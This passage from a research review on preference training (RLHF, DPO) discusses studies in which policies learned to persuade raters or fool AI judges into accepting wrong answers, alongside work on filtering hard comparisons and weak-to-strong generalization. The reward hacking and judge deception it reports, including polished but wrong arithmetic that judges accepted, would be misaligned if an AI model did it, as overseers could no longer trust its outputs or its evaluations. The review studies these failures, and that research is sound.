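The original researchers replied in a statement published with Chandna and colleagues' critique. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a deliberately simplified case built to study a problem, and say that they designed the rewards to be flawed. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has only a few minutes and cannot check a long text. They also point out that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never instructed, trained or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive people.

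The argument about imitating hurried raters is only partly right. Raters who had three minutes with the passage were right 57 to 59 percent of the time before training, so their verdicts carried some information about correctness. A reward model without the story has almost no such information, apart from how plausible the answer sounds. The researchers also say they followed earlier work in which human judges did not see the passage, but those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reply also does not justify showing the policy itself only a tenth of the story. A real developer would want the policy to have the text it is answering questions about.

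Chandna and colleagues did not challenge the human measurements, which show that a policy trained only to score well on a reward model learned arguments that also persuaded people. This was not guaranteed, because the policy never interacted with the raters, and the raters had the passage while the reward model did not. Many reward-hacking policies also produce text that any reader would reject at once.

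The claim that a standard training pipeline has this effect has lost most of its support on QuALITY. With the general reward, the one repaired run had the opposite effect on correctness. Nobody in this exchange repaired the task-specific run, which gave the largest increase in error, but its reward model lacked the story even during its own training. The lack of any gain in correctness is also poor evidence of a preference for persuasion over truth, since the policy could rarely find out the truth. (The control with gold labels did raise correctness on QuALITY, so if it used the same shortened stories, the policy had at least something to learn.)

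The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues raise this possibility but say they would be somewhat surprised if such limits explained most of the effect. The policy still received most of the problems in full, and the reward was based on how raters had been observed to behave. The main reservation is that the reward was a fixed rule, whereas a reward model trained on many raters' verdicts would also learn from the cases in which a rater tried a harder test.

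The reward model in the QuALITY experiment did not have the story. This is a flaw, but it makes the experiment informative about chance-level items, because the reward model was in the same position as a rater who cannot tell which answer is right. In the two-weight rater model, such a rater puts zero weight on correctness. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a whole dataset consists of such items, and in this case training produced persuasive answers. It is a poor guide to ordinary datasets, which mix hard items with easy ones that reward being right.

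### Training against AI judges

Two studies from 2026 replaced human raters with AI judges, which are cheap enough to allow many training runs. Both used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with known answers, but did not show the judge those answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model with 4 billion parameters solve problems and judge its own answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model answered with little written reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20 percent. After two rounds of training, the share of all answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72 to 94 percent, and the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen from 65 to 91 percent, while accuracy stayed at 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's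 overestimate of accuracy did not grow.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. A Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 percent, and a Gemma model's from 76 to 92 percent. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree did not prevent this, as the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44 to 65 percent, averaged over three runs. The wrong answers produced after training were shorter than the earlier ones and neatly presented, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

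A judge can overestimate a policy's accuracy by at most the share of its answers that are wrong, so a policy that answers most questions correctly leaves little room for this kind of hacking on average. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84 percent, and the judge's overestimate after training was 9 points instead of 74. Hacking is still possible on the hard questions the policy gets wrong.

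Zhou also found an effective defense, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This cut the false positive rate on the hacked answers to 1.2 percent, while only telling the judge to recompute the answer left the rate at 72 percent. But the defense requires a judge that can solve the problem, and this one could about 93 percent of the time when it reasoned freely. A judge that could only guess on a two-option question would still agree with half of the wrong answers. So the defense helps when judges could find the error but don't look for it, and doesn't help on items where they perform at chance.

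In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether how quickly and thoroughly a policy learns to fool its judge depends on the gap in ability between them or on the judge's quality alone. If the gap matters, a policy should fool its judge sooner when their abilities are closer. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against various judges, in 12 pairings, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

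Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is close to the accuracy of a rater who compares a correct response with a wrong one, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of unseen problems before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
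|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

The policy lost much of its arithmetic ability when trained against the three weakest judges. With the strongest judge, it kept its accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepted tripled. In one answer that this judge accepted, the larger policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

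Across all 12 pairings, hacking tended to be deeper when the judge had a lower AUC (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Depth is the share of the room for new false positives that the policy had used up late in training. AUC did not fully explain the differences, since the larger OLMo judge was fooled more than Llama or Qwen judges with only slightly higher AUCs.

The evidence on speed is less clear. Before the experiments, Wang chose two pairs of runs for which the judge's quality and the gap in ability between judge and policy predicted different results. In one pair, the small policy faced the 3-billion Qwen judge and the larger policy faced the 7-billion one. The gap was wider in the first run, so if it determined speed, false positives should have risen no faster there. The policy in that run used up half of its room for new false positives after about 26 steps,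 compared with about 90 in the second. The other pair showed the same pattern. But across all 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap, for speed or for depth. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about policies that have become more capable than their judges.

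As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller one's rose by only 2.2, which could be chance. The smaller policy may therefore have failed to improve under AI judges because training was short, not because of the judges, although short training would not explain why it collapsed under the weakest judges.

All of these judges could distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well at the start (the lowest AUC was 0.677), yet most ended up accepting the great majority of wrong answers. If the trend extends to less accurate judges, those who start at chance would do even less to prevent this. The judges also stayed fixed during training, whereas human raters can grow suspicious and developers can collect new comparisons on the trained policy's responses. New comparisons would help only if raters could still see the errors,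 and in the QuALITY experiment raters were already at or below chance by that point.

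## What happens when difficult pairs are removed or down-weighted

If raters cannot tell which of two responses is better, a developer can leave the comparison out of the training data. Llama 3's developers did something similar. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), they used DPO only on pairs whose labels marked the chosen response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses.

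Several research groups have tested removing, keeping or reweighting difficult pairs. Their results conflict, and nearly all the groups measured how difficult a pair was for a model, not for a person.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that pairs too difficult for a model make DPO work worse, even if the labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, removes such pairs in three steps:

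1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO. Doing this for three different splits gives six reference models.
2. Compute the DPO loss on each pair with the three reference models that did not train on it, and average the results. A high held-out loss marks a difficult pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses and train the final model on them, from easiest to hardest.

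Held-out loss takes less compute to measure than how late in training a model learns to rank a pair correctly, and can be used in its place. The two measures correlated at about 0.93. Different models also learned the pairs in a similar order, so a pair's difficulty is not specific to one training run.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons built from AI ratings. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing ordinary DPO with Selective DPO raised a Mistral model's win rate from 12.5 to 28.9 percent and a Llama 3 model's from 15.5 to 25.3 percent. The paper reports these gains as 9 to 16 percent, but they are percentage points, and the Mistral model's win rate more than doubled. Training on the easy pairs in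 random order worked about as well, so most of the gain came from removing the difficult ones.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs simply had wrong labels. They sorted Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset, by difficulty and flipped the labels of the hardest 40 percent. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The result is good evidence that the labels were not mostly wrong, but the test cannot distinguish pairs that are too difficult for the model from pairs that raters labeled by guessing. If raters had guessed, half of the labels would be wrong both before and after the flip.

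Model size provides better evidence for their explanation. The best share of Argilla-7k to keep was 64 percent for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 71 percent for one with 7 billion and 81 percent for one with 14 billion. Random labels don't become informative as models grow, so the larger models were presumably learning something real from pairs that only hurt the smaller ones. The percentages are rough because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model.

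The paper's examples suggest that both causes play a part. Near the point where performance began to decline, one prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and the label favors the correct total. Two of the three hardest pairs look mislabeled. In one of them, the label favors a long, gushing reply about World Cup tickets over the one-word answer the question called for.

### Keeping only the hardest pairs

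Training on only the difficult pairs can also work. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained on only the hardest tenth of four datasets, including UltraFeedback. They used an existing DPO-trained model to compute the implied margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and kept the pairs with the lowest margins.

They reason that a pair with a margin near zero changes the model more than one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But their ranking also includes negative margins, so it starts with the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the existing model. Selective DPO removes pairs like these first, because a negative margin means a loss above 0.69.

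Averaged over the four datasets, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave a win rate of 18.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, only slightly above the 17.4 percent from a random tenth and the 17.2 percent from all the data. On UltraFeedback, the benchmark's adjustment for response length eliminated the hardest tenth's advantage over the full dataset. Training reward models on the hardest tenth of one dataset, instead of all of it, lowered their accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 83.5 to 61.4 percent.

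The two studies measured difficulty with different models and trained different policies, so both results could be right. But together they make it hard to defend a general rule for removing difficult pairs or for seeking them out.

### Imitating the preferred response

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, agree that difficult pairs do harm under DPO, but attribute the harm to the training method rather than the pairs. They measured difficulty by the gap between the AI ratings of the two responses. When they ran DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs with wide, medium and narrow gaps, the results got worse as the gap narrowed.

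The MixDPO method first applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps. It then trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses in the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps, ignoring the rejected responses. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 3.7% |
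| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| MixDPO, imitating 7,387 pairs | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, imitating 18,653 pairs | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating 30,653 pairs | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Imitating the preferred response in all pairs | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Imitation helped only as a short final stage. When that stage used half of the data, the policy did worse than the starting model. The gains also depended on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, MixDPO scored 16.6 percent, lower than ordinary DPO at 20.4 percent.

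In the table, Selective DPO also loses its advantage over ordinary DPO after the adjustment for length. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, which used an earlier judge, most of the gain remained after that adjustment. Pang and colleagues also found that Selective DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on Argilla-7k (5.2 percent compared with 12.2) and on a stronger Llama model (1.1 compared with 20.3). The 1.1 percent score suggests that something went wrong in that run, so it may be weak evidence about the method.

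### When both responses become less likely

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from difficult pairs to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other.

Suppose a policy produces the preferred response 40 percent of the time, the rejected one 40 percent of the time, and other responses the remaining 20 percent. Training then cuts the preferred response to 10 percent and the rejected one to 1 percent. The loss falls because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 89 percent of the policy's outputs are now responses that no rater has compared with anything.

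Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced this effect by training a small model on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

The cause is overlap in how the model represents the two responses. Training lowers the probability of the rejected response by changing parameters that also help produce the preferred one. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the preferred and rejected responses, the researchers measure the overlap by

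$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term of the score is large when the two sums point in a similar direction. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs, grouped by score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The difference in wording between the two responses did not predict this effect.

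In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. Training instead lowered a Llama model's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and a Gemma model's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses overlapped least prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

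When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner, but the results were similar when the researchers picked it at random. Random labels can therefore do a lot of damage under DPO. The best margin for a randomly labeled pair is zero, but training on the pair can still lower the probability of both responses, which the margin does not measure.

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction training, where the probability may move to equally good responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the average likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO, but a fall alone does not mean the policy's responses got worse.

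Displacement probably does not explain the MixDPO results, because other methods designed to prevent it did not help. Pang and colleagues tried three modified losses, which gave win rates of 4.0, 7.5 and 8.5 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for ordinary DPO. Removing the tenth of pairs with the most overlap gave 13.9 percent. Imitation may instead have mainly corrected the length of responses. Compared with discarding the difficult pairs, imitating them improved the length-adjusted win rate but changed the raw one little, and Pang and colleagues say that the imitation stage counteracts overly long responses.

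Imitation is also riskier when one response is worse but raters can't tell which. Copying either response is fine if their ratings are nearly equal because they are about equally good, but if raters are guessing between a valid proof and a flawed one, the policy copies the flawed proof half the time.

### Graded labels, ties and learned weights

A developer can also give a pair less influence instead of removing it. Labels often come with a grade, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and Afsharrad and colleagues describe several ways to use it. Llama 2 required a wider margin for stronger preferences. HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to strength. Others turn grades into soft labels, so that "slightly better" might count as a 75 percent chance of being right. Afsharrad and colleagues' own method learns the margin for each grade during training, and it worked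 as well as the older methods or better.

All of these methods rely on raters knowing when they are unsure. A rater convinced by a confident tone will report a strong preference, and the comparison will count for more. The middle grade in Afsharrad and colleagues' scheme is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the responses are about equal or that the rater does not know which is better.

When several raters judge each pair, a developer can use the share who chose each response as the label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. This prevents the model from memorizing one rater's random choice. But a 50 percent label still pulls the gap between the two responses' scores toward zero, as random labels do on average. Giving the pair zero weight would preserve a correct ranking that the model had learned from easier pairs.

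Explicit ties have the same drawback. Chen and colleagues tested them on machine translation and summarization. For each sentence to be translated, they generated 32 translations and used an automatic quality score to find the best and worst (a clear pair) and the two closest in quality (a tied pair). Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse. They then changed the loss to include a probability of a tie, which is highest when the margin is zero:

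$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m-\alpha) - \sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $\alpha$ sets how large a difference must be before a judge notices it. The experiments used $\alpha = \ln 3$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With this loss, tied pairs no longer hurt performance, and they kept the policy closer to the starting model. The loss teaches the policy to treat tied responses as equally good, which is right for two equally good translations but wrong for a valid proof and a flawed one that raters cannot tell apart.

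Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a small set of trusted comparisons to set the weights. They train a reward model on a large dataset, calculate how a small change in each comparison's weight would affect the trained model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights and repeat. The large dataset contained about 155,000 votes from users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The trusted comparisons covered science, mathematics and coding, and were labeled by qualified people or by programs that checked the answers.

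With equal weights, the reward model's loss on unseen trusted comparisons was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts an even split. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped when training a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple rule that predicts weights from the text of a comparison worked on new data too.

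For chance-level items, the advantage of this approach is that gold labels can determine which comparisons count. But a comparison can get a high weight because its topic resembles the trusted set rather than because its label is right, so we can't tell from the improvement how many of the down-weighted votes were guesses. A developer would also need gold labels for some hard comparisons to learn which hard comparisons to ignore.

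### Difficult for a model or difficult for people

The studies differ in what they call difficult, and none of them measured whether people could pick the better response.

| Study | What makes a pair difficult or less useful | Where the labels came from | How the researchers scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss on held-out data | AI ratings | Mostly AI judges |
| Qi and colleagues | Low or negative margin in an existing model | People in one dataset, automated methods in three | AI judge and a reward model benchmark |
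| Pang and colleagues | Narrow gap between AI ratings | AI ratings | Mostly AI judges |
| Chen and colleagues | Narrow gap in an automatic score or a DPO margin | Automatic scores, and people for summaries | Automatic scores |
| Driss and colleagues | Increases the loss on trusted comparisons | Arena users | Loss on unseen trusted comparisons |

A pair that is difficult for a model can be easy for a person. Anyone with a calculator can check the long addition in Gao and colleagues' example, so removing that pair discards a reliable label. This may partly explain why the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 30.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.5 percent with Selective DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 percent raised the score to 28.6 percent. Gao and colleagues mention the missing mathematics as a cause, but they also found that the model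 often gave correct answers in the wrong format.

A pair can also be difficult for people but easy for a model. If raters guess at random on hard items, reference models cannot predict their labels, and the held-out loss is about 0.69. On easy items where 95 percent of raters are right, a correct label has a loss of about 0.05, so a loss-based filter would remove the guesses and keep these correct labels.

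If raters follow a shared cue, the same filter can strengthen the model's preference for that cue. In the earlier example, raters chose the more confident response on 80 percent of hard items. Reference models that have learned this preference assign a loss of 0.22 to labels that match the cue and 1.61 to labels that go against it, so the filter removes the labels against the cue first. If it removes all of these and nothing else, the confident response wins every remaining hard comparison, and the best margin for confidence rises from 1.39 to infinity. A stricter filter would also remove the other hard items, but only after removing every label that goes against the cue. Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a possible bias in the data.

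Most of the win rates above come from AI judges, which may reward a policy for learning cues such as length or polish. Adjusting for length removes only one of these cues. Tests with known answers, such as GSM8K, are better evidence of correctness, and Selective DPO did not improve on ordinary DPO on GSM8K for any of the four models that Gao and colleagues tested.

The closest existing work compares filters with people's judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. People agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the flipped ones. But where raters perform at chance, a filter could agree with them by making the same mistakes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) removes the least attentive raters, which improved DPO in a simulation. However, careful raters also guess on items they cannot judge.

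None of these studies removed comparisons because human accuracy on them was near chance. The clean experiment described earlier would, and it could use the reading questions from Wen and colleagues' study. One group of raters would first judge the items to identify the kinds of question on which accuracy is about 50 percent. A different group would supply the training labels, so that the researchers do not select items by whether their training labels happen to be right.

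The researchers would then train policies on several versions of the data:

- all comparisons
- all except those on which raters perform at chance
- all except an equal number chosen at random
- all except an equal number with the highest held-out loss
- all comparisons, with gold labels replacing the raters' choices on the chance-level items

Removing pairs at random controls for dataset size, which mattered in Qi and colleagues' results. The version with gold labels shows how much the model could have learned from the hard items if raters had judged them correctly. Running the experiment with both DPO and a separate reward model would show whether any harm comes from likelihood displacement or from the labels themselves.

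New raters would judge the trained policies' responses, and the researchers would measure correctness and false positive rates separately for easy and hard questions. A policy that never trains on hard questions has to rely on what it learned from easier ones, so it could do worse on the hard ones, and an overall average could hide that loss.

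## Whether training on easy items carries over to hard ones

Oversight often matters most on the comparisons that raters cannot judge, because people can't fix flaws they can't find. A developer who drops or down-weights these comparisons trains the model on work that people could have checked anyway, then relies on it for work they can't check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether such code is safe to run, so a developer who skips everything people can't judge would leave this potentially dangerous code out of training.

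Keeping the hard comparisons in the training data doesn't supply the missing oversight. Labels from raters who guess can weaken what the model learned from other comparisons, and labels from raters who follow a shared cue teach the model that cue. Learning the cue is worse than learning nothing about hard items, because the model might otherwise apply what it learned from easy ones.

Whether training on easy items carries over to hard ones is partly an empirical question. But people who argue about "abandoning the hard cases" also tend to confuse two different things a developer can drop.

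### Dropping comparisons and dropping prompts

RLHF uses hard prompts at two stages. The reward model first learns from comparisons of responses to hard prompts. Later, the policy is trained on hard prompts, with the reward model scoring its responses. A developer can remove hard prompts from either stage and keep them in the other.

| | Policy practices on hard prompts | Policy practices only on easy prompts |
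|---|---|---|
| **Reward model learns from hard comparisons** | Raters' errors on hard items shape the policy directly | Those errors can still spread to easy items |
| **Reward model learns only from easy comparisons** | The reward model scores hard responses by extrapolating | The policy has to extrapolate as well |

In DPO, each comparison is also a training example for the policy, so it is easy to miss that dropping a hard comparison and dropping its prompt are separate choices. Selective DPO drops the hard comparisons and therefore their prompts too, while MixDPO keeps the hard prompts and ignores only the rejected responses.

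If the developer drops the hard comparisons but keeps the hard prompts, the policy still receives a reward on every hard prompt. In the two-weight example, a reward model trained only on easy items puts all its weight on correctness, and does so on hard items too. If it can detect correctness on hard items, it will rank the responses better than the raters could. Otherwise, its scores will reflect whatever else it learned from the easy items.

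Hard prompts cause a separate problem in policy training. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula for the advantage $\hat{A}_i$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response $i$:

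$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

When a program checks the answers and every response is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one that a model gets wrong in all 64 attempts, and reports that GRPO on such problems brings little or no improvement.

A reward model rarely gives several responses exactly the same score, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30. The policy would learn nothing from these answers under a strict checker, which would give all four the same score, but a reward model's scores can change the policy as much when they are meaningless as when they are good.

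A developer can avoid this by leaving out hard prompts, but the policy may then learn less. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), researchers trained five models, each on problems of a different difficulty level, and tested them on an even mixture. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best, and those trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a contrary result for planning problems, where a model might train on three-step plans and be tested on five-step ones. Training only on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain imitation of example answers.

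As a middle course, *Cog-DRIFT* restated open-ended mathematics problems in formats that were easier to answer, and training on these versions improved performance on the originals. All of this evidence concerns how policies learn to solve problems, not what they learn from mistaken raters. It suggests that hard prompts are worth keeping if the reward is right, so their value depends heavily on how well a reward model extrapolates.

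### Clean labels on easy questions

Much of the evidence on extrapolation comes from models that answer questions, not from reward models. The best-known early result is from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They sorted questions from four datasets into easy and hard using measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. Their measure was the share of the possible gain that easy examples provided:

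$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The share of the gap recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from easy examples, divided by the gain from hard examples. If a model scores 50 percent on hard questions with no examples, 60 percent with hard examples and 58 percent with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80 percent of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy examples recovered between 70 and 100 percent.

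They also compared training on cleaner easy labels with training on noisier hard ones. Using high-school and college science questions, they assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better accuracy on the hard questions once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. When raters perform at chance, half of their labels are wrong, which is far above 20 percent, although the experiment used multiple-choice answers rather than comparisons.

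Ten examples in the prompt were often enough, so the model was probably not learning any science from them. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples instead bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever its difficulty. The easiest examples helped less, however. The model recovered 74 percent of the gap on college questions when the examples were eighth-grade questions, and 57 percent when they were third-grade questions.

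Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. Their formula is close to Bradley–Terry, with a model and a question in place of two players, so the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$. They split each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighboring levels and shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest level helped at nearby levels but not from the middle of the range upward.

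The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were mostly unrelated to difficulty for models, so many of the questions that Hase and colleagues classed as hard were probably easy for the model. For items that raters judge at chance, the relevant measure is difficulty for people, so the earlier study applies more directly. Extrapolation has the best prospects on questions that people can't judge but that are easy for the model, and the worst on questions that are hard for both, where Kordi and colleagues' results give reason for caution.

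Their design may also have limited the gains from training. The models had already been through instruction training, which may have brought out much of the relevant knowledge, and a tenth of a dataset was sometimes little more than a hundred questions.

Reward models may generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than policies do. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but reward models trained on easy problems could still judge harder ones. This would favor dropping hard comparisons while keeping hard prompts. However, all of these studies relied on questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions.

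### Weak labels on everything

Burns and colleagues, working at OpenAI, tested the opposite policy, which is to label everything and accept the mistakes. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for a human rater and the large one for a model more capable than its rater. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

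$$\text{Performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Weak-to-strong} - \text{Weak}}{\text{Ceiling} - \text{Weak}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on the original labels. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the smaller model's accuracy and the ceiling. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, large models recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. If the small model predicted 60 percent of the labels correctly and the ceiling were 70 percent, recovering 10 percent of the gap would mean an accuracy of 61 percent.

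The large models partly learned their supervisor's mistakes. When the large model was much bigger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires labels that a real developer wouldn't have. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the large model for being confident, even where it contradicts the supervisor's labels, raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the difference in size was greatest. The researchers found nothing that worked as well for reward modeling.

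These 2023 results come from old models and bear only indirectly on items where raters perform at chance. The small models' labels were better than chance, so a larger model could learn something from them. On the reward-modeling task, the ceiling came from training on raters' choices, so the experiment measured how well a model predicted those choices, whether or not they were right.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using weak teachers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. They trained each student on a teacher's labels for one preference dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on others that also concerned helpfulness, or harmlessness. The table shows, in percentage points of accuracy, how far students fell short of a strong model trained on the tested dataset's own labels.

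| How the student learned | Shortfall on the training dataset | Shortfall on other datasets | Part of the second shortfall due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| With a confidence term | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR, the researchers' own method | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

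The last column is 5.22 lower than the one before it in every row, which is how far a strong model still fell short when it learned from the original labels but on the wrong dataset. With plain weak labels, the change of dataset therefore reduced accuracy over four times as much as the poor labels did.

Some of that may reflect disagreement between the datasets about which response is better, rather than failed extrapolation. They differ in their prompts, response styles and labelers (crowdworkers for one, an AI system for another). They also don't differ systematically in difficulty. Still, if a developer plans to train a reward model only on easy comparisons, the result is a reason to take them from the same fields as the hard ones, since clean labels on casual conversation may prepare the model poorly for judging proofs.

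ANCHOR penalizes the student when its internal representations drift from the pretrained model's, on the theory that preference training on one dataset damages knowledge useful elsewhere. For a Llama student trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on Anthropic's, the penalty raised its lead over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. A Qwen student trained the same way scored 2.6 points below its teacher on the same test.

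### Dividing a labeling budget

A developer can usually spend part of the labeling budget on a few good labels for hard items, rather than labeling everything badly or labeling only the easy items. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, worked out the best way to split a budget between good and weak labels on simple yes-or-no tasks. They assumed that a good label costs $1 and a weak one, from a small model, costs 10 cents. They trained a larger model on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

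| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, a mix with 90 percent weak labels contains roughly 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 good ones for $135, so about half the money goes to each. A developer with much less money can't afford enough good labels to matter, while one with much more would be wasting money on weak labels. Larger models needed fewer examples, which further favors good labels.

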